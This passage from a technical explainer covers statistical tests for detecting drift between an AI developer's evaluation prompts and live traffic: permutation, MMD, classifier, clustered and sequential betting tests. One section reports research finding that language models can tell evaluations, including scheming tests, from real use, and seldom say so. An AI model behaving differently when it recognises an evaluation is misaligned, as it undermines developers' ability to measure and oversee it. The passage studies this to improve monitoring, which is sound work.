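- Because the pool is exchangeable, the reordered list was exactly as likely as the original.

So swapping the held-out prompts does not change their joint distribution with φ, g and the training prompts. This is the general condition, with D consisting of φ, g and the training prompts. Each held-out prompt still shifts the encoder slightly towards itself, as with the fitted average earlier, but the effect is now equal for evaluation and deployment prompts.

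Tian and colleagues found that the extra stage clearly improved power in small samples. With 200 real and 200 generated digits, it raised the power of a test on a classifier's raw outputs from 25% to 49%. With 200 real and 200 generated photographs, the power rose from 15% to 40%. The stage helped a deep kernel less, raising its average power on the photographs from 59% to 67% over samples of 200 to 1,000, compared with 62% for MMD-FUSE.

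Methods that guess the missing labels and train on the guesses, or that assume similar items share a label, helped when the two distributions were well separated. When the distributions overlapped heavily, the method that had performed best on well-separated distributions cut power from 78% to 65% with the largest samples. Heavy overlap is normal in drift detection, where most prompts could have come from either sample. For text, the equivalent of the autoencoder stage might be to train the encoder a little further to predict hidden words in the 2,000 prompts.

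The same symmetry allows a classifier to be trained to find differences between the samples without a conventional split. AdaDetect uses this approach to find novel items while limiting the share of false discoveries. The developer could set aside 500 evaluation prompts, mix the other 500 with all 1,000 deployment prompts, and remove the labels from the mixture. She would then train a classifier to tell the set-aside prompts from the mixture. If traffic has drifted, the classifier will tend to learn what is new and score the deployment prompts in the mixture higher than the evaluation prompts there. Shuffling labels within the mixture is valid because the classifier treated all 1,500 prompts in it alike.

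Pooled fitting is fragile, since the labels can get back in through steps that few people would think of as using them:

- **Early stopping.** The developer stops training when the loss on the evaluation prompts is lowest.
- **File order.** The training program reads the evaluation prompts first and the deployment prompts last, and the latest batches influence the encoder most. This is why the first stage begins with a shuffle.
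- **Separate preparation.** A script centres or rescales each sample by its own average, or deletes deployment prompts that resemble evaluation prompts but not the reverse.
- **Reweighting.** The training loss gives more weight to the smaller sample.
- **Tuning to the result.** The developer changes the number of dimensions until the p-value falls.

Even mild reuse of the test data to choose an encoder can raise the false alarm rate. Suppose training produces ten versions of an encoder that are equally good on new prompts, and any two versions' losses on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.9. The developer keeps the version with the lowest average loss on the 1,000 evaluation prompts, then tests whether deployment prompts have a higher loss than those same prompts. At α = 0.05, she would get a false alarm about 9% of the time.

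### Refitting for every shuffle

The developer can also train the model on the real labels if she retrains it from scratch and recomputes the test statistic T after every shuffle. She defines T as the result of the whole procedure of training on a labelled pool and measuring how well the trained model separates the two groups. All the fitting happens inside T, so T is the same function for every ordering and the original proof applies.

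Retraining on every shuffle can be slow. If training takes ten minutes, 999 shuffles take about a week. Kübler and colleagues dismiss the approach as prohibitive for real applications, but simple models can be refit quickly. In the least-squares classifier from the previous section, the fitted values are a fixed 2,000 × 2,000 matrix multiplied by the list of labels, so the computer builds the matrix once and each refit takes a single multiplication. Each refit would explain about 38% of the variation in the shuffled labels, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, so the test would reject only if the classifier explained at least about 41% of the variation in the real labels.

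A more serious problem is that a flexible model can leave the test unable to detect drift. Suppose the classifier can fit any labelling of the pool perfectly, and T is its accuracy on the prompts it trained on. Then T is 100% for the real labels and after every shuffle. Every shuffle ties with the real value, so p = 1 whatever the data. The test never raises a false alarm, but it also never detects drift, even if every deployment prompt is in a different language from every evaluation prompt.

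Large neural networks can memorise labels in this way, and so can much simpler models. With 768 coordinates, a flat boundary can separate almost any random labelling of the pool when each sample has 500 prompts, but almost none when each has 1,000. A test that works at one sample size can therefore be useless at half that size.

Measuring accuracy on held-out prompts, which the classifier did not train on, removes the problem of memorised labels. Kim, Ramdas and colleagues compare two ways to do this in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two-Sample Testing*. One is ordinary sample splitting, which trains the classifier once and shuffles only the held-out labels. The other shuffles all the labels and retrains after each shuffle. A classifier that memorises shuffled training labels still gets only about half of the held-out labels right, so real drift can still be detected.

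Retraining also allows cross-validation, which ordinary splitting does not. The developer divides the pool into five parts and scores each part with a classifier trained on the other four, so the average accuracy uses all 2,000 prompts. The five classifiers share training data, and no simple formula gives the distribution of their average accuracy, but the developer can estimate its null distribution by repeating the whole procedure after each shuffle. With 999 shuffles plus the original labeling, this requires 5,000 training runs.

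### Fusing a fixed set of statistics

When the only thing to learn is which of several ready-made statistics works best, repeating the choice for every shuffle costs little. This gives a valid way to try five public encoders. The developer computes all five statistics for the real labels and for the same 999 shuffles. For each labelling and each encoder c, she finds the rank r<sub>c</sub>, the share of the 1,000 labellings with a statistic at least as large. She then combines the five ranks into one score per labelling and asks how often a shuffled score matches or exceeds the real one. Taking the smallest rank would be valid. English and colleagues use a smoother combination,

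$$\Lambda = \sum_c w_c\, r_c^{-\tau},$$

with the weights w<sub>c</sub> and the exponent τ fixed in advance. With τ = 0.5, as in their experiments, an encoder that ranks the real labels first out of 1,000 contributes 31.6 times its weight, and one that ranks them in the middle contributes 1.4 times. The strongest evidence dominates, but every shuffled labelling had the same opportunity to find an encoder that favoured it. They prove that the false alarm rate stays within α, even though the encoders' results depend on one another. The candidates can also come from the unlabelled pool, but choosing τ to favour the real labels would invalidate the result.

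MMD-FUSE applies a similar soft maximum directly to normalised MMD estimates from many kernels. The ranks put different kinds of statistics on a common scale, so the developer could combine an MMD on embeddings with a comparison of word counts.

The second of the October 2026 tests trains no network. It blends every evaluation embedding x with every deployment embedding y and adds noise z, once as αx + βy + γz and once with x and y swapped. If P = Q, the swap does not change the distribution of the blends. The test statistic is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of blends, a measure of difference that is zero for identical distributions. Different amounts of noise reveal differences at different scales, so English and colleagues developed rank fusion to combine the results across noise levels.

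On the nine clusters with 360 points per sample, the test's power was 99.9%, compared with 93% for MMD-FUSE. In a second experiment, one sample of 200 digit images lacked 4s, 6s and 8s, and the test detected this 77% of the time, compared with 62% for MMD-FUSE. When only the 8s were missing, the detection rates were 12% and 10%. The cluster data had two dimensions and the digit images had 49. English and colleagues leave higher dimensions to future work, so these results are little evidence of how the test would perform on 768-dimensional embeddings. The method also needs a lot of computation for one that involves no training. With the 256 integration points used in the experiments, the developer's 2,000 prompts would need about a billion kernel evaluations at each noise setting.

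### Correcting the threshold for the choice

Kübler and colleagues use the full sample both to choose a test and to run it, and make up for this by raising the threshold. By the earlier formula for the overall false alarm rate, it is enough that the threshold for test i satisfies

$$\Pr(\text{test } i \text{ rejects} \mid \text{choose test } i) \le \alpha$$

for every i. Under sample splitting the choice is independent of the test data, so the ordinary threshold already satisfies this.

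Consider a choice between two kernels whose standardised MMD estimates are independent and standard normal when P = Q. The developer selects the larger. Given the value of the runner-up, the winner follows a normal distribution cut off below at that value, and the corrected p-value is

$$p = \frac{1-\Phi(\text{winner})}{1-\Phi(\text{runner-up})}.$$

If the winning kernel's statistic is 2.5 and the runner-up's is 1.0, the uncorrected p-value is 0.006 and the corrected one is 0.04. If the runner-up's is 2.3, the corrected p-value is 0.58, even though both statistics are strong evidence of drift. This happens because the correction takes the runner-up's value as given, and 2.5 is unsurprising for a statistic that had to exceed 2.3 to win.

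Combining the kernels avoids this. If the developer allows any weights and picks the weighted sum of the two estimates that is the most standard errors above zero, that sum is √(2.5² + 2.3²), or 3.4, standard errors above zero. When P = Q, this maximum follows a chi distribution with two degrees of freedom, so the p-value is 0.003. Kübler and colleagues recommend keeping the constraint on the weights described earlier. They report more power than with sample splitting, whatever the proportions of the split.

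The correction relies on the candidate statistics being jointly normal, so Kübler and colleagues use each observation only once. With 1,000 prompts per sample, each MMD estimate averages over 500 groups of four prompts, while the usual MMD estimate uses all 499,500 pairs within each sample. The calculation is very fast, but it discards most of the available comparisons, and the false alarm rate is only approximately α. The method suits a short list of kernels, which a trained encoder with thousands of parameters does not provide.

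### Learning from other traffic

The developer can train the encoder on prompts outside both samples. The encoder is then fixed before the test begins, and all 2,000 prompts remain available for testing.

She may have more training data than she thinks, because only the 1,000 evaluation prompts needed graded responses and the encoder can train on ungraded ones. If the old logs still exist, she can draw several thousand more prompts from the same period as the evaluation sample, draw as many from this week, and train the encoder to tell the two sets apart. This would resemble the best arrangement in the nine-cluster experiment, which had 96% power, compared with 56% for splitting. The extra prompts must be independent of the two samples, so one user's prompts should not appear in both the training data and the test.

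If the old logs are gone, traffic from other periods can be used instead. An encoder trained to separate January's traffic from June's may have learned which features tend to change. Liu and colleagues' *Meta Two-Sample Testing* develops this idea for small samples, learning kernels from many related pairs of datasets and adapting them to the pair being tested. Any prompts used for that adaptation must be excluded from the final test.

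*Learning Deep Kernels* warns that features learned on a substitute task help only if they suit the difference between P and Q, which is hard to know beforehand. An encoder trained on related data, such as past traffic, might capture seasonal changes of subject but miss the phrasing that distinguishes a new jailbreak. The false alarm rate would still be correct, but the test could have little power against the drift that matters most.

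### The designs side by side

The table assumes 1,000 prompts per sample and 999 shuffles.

| Design | False alarm rate | Prompts in the final test | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split each sample | At most α, for any training on the training half | 1,000 with an even split | One training run |
| Fit on the unlabelled pool | At most α, if no step uses the labels | 2,000, or 1,000 if a labelled stage follows on an even split | One or two training runs |
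| Refit for every shuffle | At most α | 2,000 | 1,000 training runs, or 5,000 with five-part cross-validation; small for least squares |
| Fuse a fixed set of statistics | At most α | 2,000 | No training, but every statistic for every shuffle |
| Correct for selection | About α in large samples | 2,000, each used once per kernel | Very low; no shuffles |
| Train on other data | At most α, if that data is independent of both samples | 2,000 | One training run, reusable in later weeks |

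## When real traffic and an evaluation set can be exchangeable

All these designs control false alarms only if the prompts would be exchangeable in the absence of drift. Exchangeability depends on how the developer collected the two samples, and no choice of encoder can create it. Most safety evaluations fail this condition from the start because their developers didn't draw the prompts from traffic.

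### Evaluations that models recognise

Williams and colleagues tested how well GPT-5.2 can tell evaluations from real use. GPT-5.2 wrote the replies in three kinds of transcript: real ChatGPT conversations, simulated ones in which it regenerated the last reply of a real conversation, and standard evaluations. The evaluations ranged from tests for scheming, in which a model secretly works against its instructions, to competition mathematics and programming tasks. A fresh copy of GPT-5.2 then classified each transcript as real traffic or an evaluation. It labelled between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts from each type of evaluation as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of real traffic and 5.12% of simulated traffic.

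GPT-5.2 takes the place of the trained classifier in a classifier two-sample test. It is accurate enough that a test on five evaluation transcripts and five real ones would reject exchangeability at α = 0.05 at least 96% of the time. Its input included the replies as well as the prompts, but the same model wrote all the replies, so the transcripts would have matched if the prompts and tools had. GPT-5.2 may have been trained on some of the public evaluations, but it identified the two private ones almost as reliably.

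In its reasoning, the model mostly cited format, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called solution.py. Most of the real conversations it mistook for evaluations came from users trying it out or asking for help with schoolwork. Embeddings capture differences in format well, so a test comparing such an evaluation with traffic would almost always reject exchangeability. It would have done so on the day of the evaluation too, so the rejection is not evidence of drift.

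The simulated conversations were much closer to real ones, but not identical. With more than 200,000 of each, the gap between 5.12% and 5.38% is about four standard errors, assuming the conversations were independent. With 1,000 of each, it would be about a quarter of a standard error, and the developer would almost never detect it.

Other models can also tell evaluations from real use. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 evaluation transcripts and 333 from public records of real use. Twelve models judged each transcript by answering up to five questions about it, such as whether the requester seemed to need the output or only to be measuring the model. Their AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. With samples of this size, even 0.76 is about twelve standard errors above chance. Li and colleagues used a fifth of the transcripts to choose each judge's questions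 from 21,699 possible combinations, so a developer who turned this into a formal test would have to leave that fifth out of the final comparison.

In the same work, six models each judged deployment transcripts written by all six, and every judge rated those from Claude Opus 4.5 the most like real use. Which model wrote a transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in scores, and the effect remained after another model regenerated up to nine of the last messages. This affects the developer because a prompt includes the earlier turns of its conversation. If she upgraded her model between the two samples, the evaluation prompts contain the old model's replies and the deployment prompts contain the new one's. The test may then reject even though users are asking for the same things. Embedding only the users' turns would remove most of the difference.

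Models seldom mention that they have recognised an evaluation. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for a distinction between evaluation and real use in the internal activations of six open models. They used 16 pairs of short prompts from earlier research, in which one prompt announced a real user and the other an AI evaluator, and averaged the differences in activations to get a direction. Scoring new prompts along that direction separated WildChat conversations from questions in an honesty test with an AUC above 0.7 in the best layer of every model. Picking the best layer afterwards inflates the AUC, but 0.7 is nearly five standard errors above chance for 100 prompts of each kind, too far for a choice among several dozen layers to explain. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's replies to the honesty test gave no sign that it suspected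 an evaluation. A developer therefore cannot take a lack of such remarks as evidence that her evaluation resembles traffic.

Imitating deployment more closely can fix part of the problem. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, separates evaluation cues in the environment, such as unrealistic files and tools, from cues in the task itself. Evaluators can make the environment more realistic, but many of the risks they test for arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably do not yet perform in deployment. For those evaluations, P and Q must differ, so testing whether P = Q is not useful.

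Equal distributions are a sensible hypothesis when evaluators sampled their prompts from traffic, as the developer did. The hypothesis can also be sensible within each type of use, if the samples differ overall but should match within each type.

### Matching contexts

Suppose coding requests make up 20% of the evaluation sample and 50% of this week's traffic, because a new customer writes software. The developer knows this and wants to test whether anything else differs. She can shuffle labels separately within the two types of request. The pool contains 700 coding prompts, of which 500 carry the deployment label, and 1,300 others, of which 500 do. Every shuffle keeps those counts, so the change in the mix is present in all of them and cannot by itself make the test statistic for the real labelling unusual. These shuffles form a subgroup, so the earlier proof applies, and it requires only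 that the prompts be exchangeable within each type.

This does not work for a context such as the time of day, where hardly any two prompts have the same value. Cobb and Van Looveren (2022), in *Context-Aware Drift Detection*, borrow a solution from research on medical treatments. Let c be the context of a prompt. The analyst fits a model for

$$e(c) = \Pr(\text{deployment} \mid c),$$

the chance that a pooled prompt with context c comes from the deployment sample. Each "shuffle" then gives every prompt a new label by tossing a coin weighted by e(c). In the coding example the coin would land on "deployment" 71% of the time for coding prompts and 38% for the rest, which reproduces the actual mix on average. The resulting p-value is only approximate, since the analyst has to estimate e(c).

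To compute the statistic, Cobb and Van Looveren set aside some of the deployment contexts, say a quarter. For each one, they compute an MMD that gives weight only to prompts with similar contexts, then average the results. The test therefore compares night-time prompts with other night-time prompts, and gives more weight to contexts that are common in deployment.

One experiment used numbers whose average depended on the context. When the deployment contexts covered a slightly narrower range than the reference contexts, ordinary two-sample tests raised far too many false alarms, while the new test stayed calibrated. Selecting reference items to match the deployment contexts also worked in this simple case, but it broke down in an experiment on photographs, where the context was a classifier's six predicted probabilities. On the photographs, the new test was more powerful than an ordinary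 MMD test when one or two of the six classes had changed, and about equally powerful when three or more had.

The method needs overlap, meaning that every context found in deployment must have some chance of appearing in the evaluation sample. Suppose 30 of this week's 1,000 deployment prompts are in a language that no evaluation prompt used. For that language e(c), the probability that a prompt with context c comes from deployment, is 1. Those 30 prompts keep their deployment label in every shuffle, and there are no evaluation prompts in the same language to compare them with. The developer has to count and report such prompts separately, and they may be the ones that matter most for safety.

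*General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) proves that when the context is continuous, a test that controls false alarms for all distributions has no power against any alternative. If no two prompts have exactly the same context, a difference between them could always be due to the context. A useful test therefore has to assume that prompts with similar contexts have similar distributions, and its false alarm rate depends on that assumption.

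A context-matched test also does not detect changes in the mix of contexts, which can affect the harm rate. In the drug-dose example, the share of those questions rose from 1% to 5% and the harm rate tripled. A developer who used topic as the context would get no alarm. To detect the increase, she would have to measure the harm rate for each topic and weight it by its share of this week's traffic.

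Evaluation prompts match real traffic most closely when the two share identical conversation histories. Williams and colleagues used this kind of match to check simulated sessions of a coding agent inside OpenAI, in which a language model stood in for the agent's tools. They gave GPT-5.4, acting as the judge, the shared history and two continuations in random order, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. With the most basic tool simulator, it chose the simulated continuation 11.6% of the time. When the researchers gave the simulator the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network access, the error rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce. They had improved the simulator and the judge against each other over eight rounds, so a different judge might still find a difference.

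### Users, templates and days

Even prompts that come from traffic may not be independent of one another. One person's requests tend to resemble each other, and a business may send thousands of prompts built from one template. If a sample of n prompts contains k from each user, and the scores of any two prompts from one user have correlation ρ, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl[1+(k-1)\rho\bigr],$$

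where σ² is the variance of a single score. Suppose each of the developer's samples has ten prompts from each of 100 users, no user appears in both, and ρ = 0.2. The bracket is then 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. Shuffling individual prompts breaks up the users, so the shuffled differences vary about as much as they would for independent prompts. The real difference has 2.8 times that variance, and a two-sided test at α = 0.05 gives a false alarm about 24% of the time.

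If the same 100 users supply both samples, their stable habits cancel out of the difference between the samples, and the false alarm rate falls to about 3%. The test is then valid, but it has less power to detect drift than it could.

The amount of clustering in a sample depends on how many users wrote its prompts. If a million prompts came from 100,000 users who sent ten each, a random sample of 1,000 would contain only four or five pairs from the same user, which would make almost no difference. But if one user contributes 40 near-identical requests to a sample of 1,000, with correlation 0.9 between them, the variance of the sample average is multiplied by 2.4.

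Clustering is far stronger in research that predicts people's health from wearable sensors. Alve (2026), in *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation*, simulated studies of 20 to 80 participants with 8 to 30 records each, where the records had no relation to the outcome. Tests that treated the records as independent rejected 70% to 80% of the time at a nominal 5%, and adding participants did not lower that rate. *Permutation tests under a rotating sampling plan with clustered data* (2020) found lower false alarm rates in simulated surveys, between 9% and 14% in one setting.

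Both works fix the problem by permuting whole clusters. For the developer, this means giving each user one label and moving all of that user's prompts together. The test then requires users to be exchangeable, but each user's prompts can depend on one another in any way. Alve's rejection rates fell to between 2.5% and 10%, which is compatible with 5% given the 40 to 60 simulations behind each figure. In the survey simulations, the highest rate was 6.4%.

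A user who appears in both samples has no single label, so the developer can instead randomly swap that user's whole set of old prompts with their set of new ones. This assumes that, without drift, the two sets were equally likely to have come in either order. The developer can combine these swaps with permutations of the users who appear in only one sample.

Keeping one random prompt per user is simpler, but in the example it would shrink each sample from 1,000 prompts to 100. Permuting whole users retains about as much information as 357 independent prompts would provide. Taking one prompt per user also changes what is being tested, because it gives every user equal weight, while a harm rate gives every prompt equal weight. If 1% of users send half of all prompts, their share of the sample drops from 50% to 1%, and the test may miss drift among them.

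Many users can share a template, and each user can work with several templates. Moving whole users then still splits up the templates. *Finite-sample Valid Permutation Inference under Multi-way Clustering* (2026) develops permutation tests for data with groups that overlap in this way. In its simulations, two of the standard methods raised too many false alarms when the correlation was strong, but the permutation test's false-alarm rate stayed below 5%. Those simulations concerned regression on pairs of units, so a developer would need to adapt the method for prompts.

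News events, school terms and outages affect everyone who writes on the same day, so even prompts from different users are dependent. The developer's deployment sample covers a single week, which will differ somewhat from any other. To test whether that week is unusual compared with other weeks, she needs to permute whole weeks. With 19 earlier weeks for comparison, there are 20 possible labellings, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.05, however many prompts each week contains.

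Swapping days rather than whole weeks gives more possible labellings. If each sample covers one week, an analyst can pair the days by weekday and swap the members of each pair at random, which gives 128 labellings. Swapping all seven pairs leaves the distance between the samples unchanged, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/128, or about 0.016. But neighbouring days often share the same news, and if they do, even whole days are not independent.

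If all of a user's prompts fall in one sample, the permutation has to move them together as a cluster. Prompts should instead be shuffled within a context, such as a language or a product, when that context occurs in both samples. Alve likewise says that studies with several sites or families should permute participants only within each site or family.

### Filters and sampling rules

Privacy rules and technical limits determine which prompts a developer can use. Williams and colleagues studied only ChatGPT conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded Temporary Chats, employees' conversations, ChatGPT Enterprise, API use, the coding product Codex, and any conversation with a file attached. Software also removed identifying information. Williams and colleagues note that their results best represent this filtered traffic.

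If the developer's evaluation sample went through all these steps but she draws the deployment sample from raw logs, the samples would differ even if traffic had not changed. De-identification alone could cause this. If the software replaces names with a placeholder and 30% of prompts contain a name, a classifier that looks for the placeholder is right 65% of the time. The test correctly rejects the hypothesis that the two samples have the same distribution, but the cause is the data processing.

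Applying the same filter to both samples solves this. If a filter keeps prompt x with probability a(x), the remaining prompts have a distribution proportional to a(x)P(x) in one sample and a(x)Q(x) in the other. These distributions are equal whenever P = Q. However, the test then covers only what the filter lets through. If the filter removes prompts with file attachments and a new kind of misuse arrives mainly in attachments, the filtered samples can match even though the full traffic has changed.

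The same rule can filter the two samples differently. If the rule depends on consent, a new privacy notice can change who opts out. An updated de-identification program may remove more than the old one did, so the developer should run the current version on both samples, starting from the original evaluation prompts if she still has them.

Exchangeability also depends on the unit of sampling. Williams and colleagues drew user turns at random, so long conversations were more likely to be sampled than short ones. If half of all conversations have one turn and half have nine, sampling by turn takes 90% of the prompts from long conversations, while drawing a conversation first and then one of its turns takes 50%. A developer who switched between the two schemes would find large apparent drift in prompt length and everything correlated with it.

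She can check for such problems by splitting one week's raw prompts at random, sending half through the procedure that produced the evaluation sample and half through the current one, and running the test. The random split rules out drift between the halves, so repeated rejections would show that the procedures differ.

### Testing every week

A developer who monitors traffic will run the test many times. If she ran 52 independent tests a year at α = 0.05, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95<sup>52</sup>, or 93%.

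That figure assumes a new evaluation sample every week. If she keeps comparing new traffic with the same 1,000 evaluation prompts, the results are correlated. For a two-sided comparison of average scores, the chance of at least one false alarm in the year is then about 63%. The expected number is still 2.6, so the false alarms bunch together. An evaluation sample that is slightly unusual by chance will keep producing them, and the developer could easily mistake a run of rejections for confirmation of drift.

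Dividing α by 52 limits the chance of any false alarm in the year to 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. A test then raises an alarm only if its p-value is below about 0.001. The developer must also decide in advance how many tests she will run, rather than look at the data each morning and stop when the result seems clear.

Shekhar and Ramdas (2021), in *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting*, developed a test that permits this. The developer starts with an imaginary wealth of K<sub>0</sub> = 1 and bets that P and Q differ. In round t she does the following:

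1. Using only earlier prompts, she chooses a function g<sub>t</sub> with values between −1/2 and 1/2 and a fraction λ<sub>t</sub> of her wealth to stake.
2. She draws a new evaluation prompt X<sub>t</sub> and a new deployment prompt Y<sub>t</sub>.
3. She updates her wealth:

$$K_t = K_{t-1}\bigl(1+\lambda_t\,[g_t(X_t)-g_t(Y_t)]\bigr).$$

She rejects P = Q if her wealth ever reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 0.05.

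If P = Q, the expected value of the square bracket is zero whatever function she chose, so the game is fair. Suppose she stops as soon as she has 20. In a fair game her expected wealth can never exceed the 1 she started with, so the probability of ever reaching 20 is at most 1/20. This result is known as Ville's inequality. It lets her check her wealth after every prompt for as long as she likes, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm is still at most 5%.

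If P ≠ Q, a good choice of g<sub>t</sub> makes the wealth grow. Shekhar and Ramdas estimate the MMD's witness function from the earlier prompts and keep adjusting it. Their test stops early when the difference is large and continues when it is small, so the developer doesn't have to guess the sample size beforehand.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2023), in *Sequential Predictive Two-Sample and Independence Testing*, replace the witness function with a classifier. A coin toss decides whether the next prompt comes from the evaluation or the deployment source, and the developer bets on the classifier's prediction. She trains the classifier on that prompt only after settling the bet. She can therefore use every prompt for both testing and training, instead of splitting the data between them. She can also change the classifier's architecture during the test. In an experiment with photographs of facial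 expressions, their test needed fewer images than the sequential MMD test to reach full power.

How quickly her wealth reaches 20 depends on the classifier's accuracy. If it is right 60% of the time and she stakes 20% of her wealth on each guess, her wealth grows by about 2% per prompt and reaches 20 after roughly 150 prompts. In the earlier example, where 2% of deployment prompts were of a new kind, the best possible accuracy was 51%. At that accuracy the best stake is 2%, and reaching 20 takes about 15,000 prompts on average. A single test with a sample size fixed in advance would have an even chance of rejecting with about 6,800 prompts. A real classifier also has to learn as it goes, which takes longer in both cases.

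About half of those 15,000 prompts must come from the evaluation period, and each can be used only once, so the developer would need more old traffic than her 1,000 evaluation prompts. If she reused those prompts, the classifier would soon have trained on all of them. It could then recognise them and win bets even without drift.

Both tests remain valid when the distributions change over time, provided that P and Q change together. Shekhar and Ramdas point out that permutation tests do not apply in that situation, because the order of the data carries information. Validity under shared drift would help a developer compare two live streams, such as traffic from users who consent to evaluation and traffic from all users. Either test can still reject if this week's prompts have changed relative to a fixed archive.

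In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tracked the scores of four classifiers that screen prompts for harmful content, in effect using each as an encoder with one output. The main method compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference set using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Each simulated stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a shifted source, such as jailbreaks or paraphrased harmful requests. In 86.8% of 800 runs, the monitor raised an alarm after the change and raised none on a matching stream without a change. With the window of 100, the alarm came about 40 prompts after the change on average. This drift was easy to detect because most of the new prompts were harmful and almost none of the old ones were.

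The monitor's alarm threshold came from simulated streams without drift, and its false alarm rate varied between 2% and 9.5% depending on the classifier. Leong also tried a betting method. Each new score gets a p-value against the reference set, and the bet's wealth is multiplied by 0.3p<sup>−0.7</sup>, which averages 1 when p is uniform. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the wealth by 7.5, and one of 0.5 roughly halves it. After a long period without drift, a single bet would have almost no wealth left when drift began, so the method starts a new bet at every step and keeps the latest 50 running. It raises an alarm if the wealth of any bet reaches 1,000, which is 50 divided by 0.05.

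False alarm rates were between 0% and 1% on 200 streams per classifier. Leong does not claim the lifelong guarantee of the original betting tests, because new bets keep starting and every p-value uses the same reference set. The test streams also reused the 500 reference scores, which made them unusually similar to the reference. The low false alarm rates came with lower power for two of the classifiers, where the betting method detected only 57% to 77% of shifts.

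A monitor calibrated on uniform data can raise many more false alarms on real traffic. When Leong ran the Kolmogorov–Smirnov monitor for one classifier on a more varied stream of production prompts, its false alarm rate was 5.4 times as high until the threshold was recalibrated on representative traffic.

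## How large a shift must be to be detected

Whether the developer's samples are large enough, her fourth premise, depends on how much of the traffic has changed. Suppose a fraction e of this week's prompts comes from a new source, such as people using a new jailbreak, and the rest follow the evaluation distribution. If V is the distribution of the new prompts, then

$$Q = (1-e)\,P + e\,V.$$

### A limit for every test

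With n independent deployment prompts, the chance that none of them comes from the new source is (1 − e)<sup>n</sup>. When that happens, the two samples look exactly as they would without drift, and a test with a false alarm rate of at most α rejects with probability at most α. At best, the test rejects in all other cases. So

$$\text{power} \;\le\; \alpha(1-e)^n + 1-(1-e)^n \;\le\; \alpha + 1-(1-e)^n .$$

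If a new source produces 1 in 100,000 deployment prompts and α = 0.05, the test's power is at most about 6% with a sample of 1,000 deployment prompts, 14.5% with 10,000 and 68% with 100,000. No choice of encoder or statistic can raise this limit, which would also apply to a person who read every sampled prompt. The limit is lower if the new prompts arrive in bursts from a few users, because a sample is then more likely to miss them all.

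Such rare sources can matter. If a new source supplied 1 in 10,000 prompts and always drew a violent response, it would raise the rate of violent responses that Williams and colleagues measured from 13.7 to about 23.7 per 100,000. No test on 1,000 deployment prompts could detect that source more than 14.5% of the time.

The developer can get near the limit only if she knows what to look for. Suppose her encoder gives a 1 to every prompt from the new source and a 0 to every other prompt. If there are k ones, all in the deployment sample, a random shuffle puts them all there again with probability about 1/2<sup>k</sup>. Four ones give a p-value of 0.06 and five give 0.03, so she needs five to reject at the 0.05 level. A source that makes up 0.5% of prompts supplies five on average, but it supplies at least five in only 56% of samples. For 80% power, its share has to be about 0.67%.

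More prompts from the evaluation period would help, and they don't need to be graded. With 19,000 of them and 1,000 prompts from this week, a single sighting in this week's sample gives a p-value of 1,000/20,000, or 0.05, which is just enough to reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level.

### Why general-purpose distances need more data

The MMD compares averages over all prompts, and a small new source barely moves an average. For any function f,

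$$\mathbb{E}_Q f - \mathbb{E}_P f = e\,\big(\mathbb{E}_V f - \mathbb{E}_P f\big).$$

Consider deployment traffic in which a fraction e comes from a new source and the rest still matches the evaluation prompts. Every difference in means between the prompts and the traffic is e times what it would be if the new source had replaced all the traffic, so the MMD is proportional to e and the squared MMD to e². Chance variation in the estimated squared MMD shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the sample size, so n has to grow roughly as 1/e² to keep the same power when e falls.

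For a concrete case, let ordinary embeddings be standard normal in d = 768 dimensions, and let the new prompts have the same spread around a centre 10 units away. (Two random ordinary prompts are about 39 units apart.) The statistic is the squared distance between the average embeddings, which is the squared MMD with a linear kernel. Drift moves the average by 10e, and the estimate has a standard deviation of about 2√(2d)/n without drift, so the signal in standard deviations is

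$$\frac{(10e)^2}{2\sqrt{2d}/n} \approx 1.3\,e^2 n .$$

The table gives the approximate number of prompts per sample for 80% power at α = 0.05.

| Share of new prompts | Minimum for any test | Counting known new prompts | Distance between averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14 | 66 | 250 |
| 1% | 138 | 670 | 20,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,390 | 6,700 | 2 million |
| 0.001% | 139,000 | 670,000 | 20 billion |

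With the developer's 1,000 prompts per sample, new prompts must make up about 5% of traffic for the distance between averages to detect them 80% of the time. If the new prompts were only 5 units away, she would need about four times as many prompts to detect a given small share equally often.

A trained classifier can in principle do much better. Kübler, Stimper and colleagues (2022) study tests that compare the average of one learned function between the samples in *AutoML Two-Sample Test*. They prove that, for samples of equal size, the most powerful function is the probability that a prompt came from the first sample rather than the second, which an ordinary classifier estimates. If new and old prompts never overlap, this probability is the same for every old prompt and zero for every new one. The best function therefore distinguishes new prompts from old ones just as the counting encoder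 does. Because it is constant on old prompts, they add no noise, which is why n grows only as 1/e in the counting column.

The classifier still has to learn that function from examples. At a share of 0.5%, an even split would put only two or three new prompts in the training half. Splitting the data also reduces the test's power, whatever the share.

Another option is a statistic designed for rare differences. *Higher Criticism to Compare Two Large Frequency Tables* (Donoho and Kipnis, 2020) runs an exact binomial test on each category and checks whether there are more small p-values than chance would produce. Applied to word counts, this could reveal a handful of words that a new jailbreak had made more common, even if thousands of others had not changed. Words in the same prompt are not independent, so the developer would have to compute the overall p-value by shuffling whole prompts.

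### How dimension affects power

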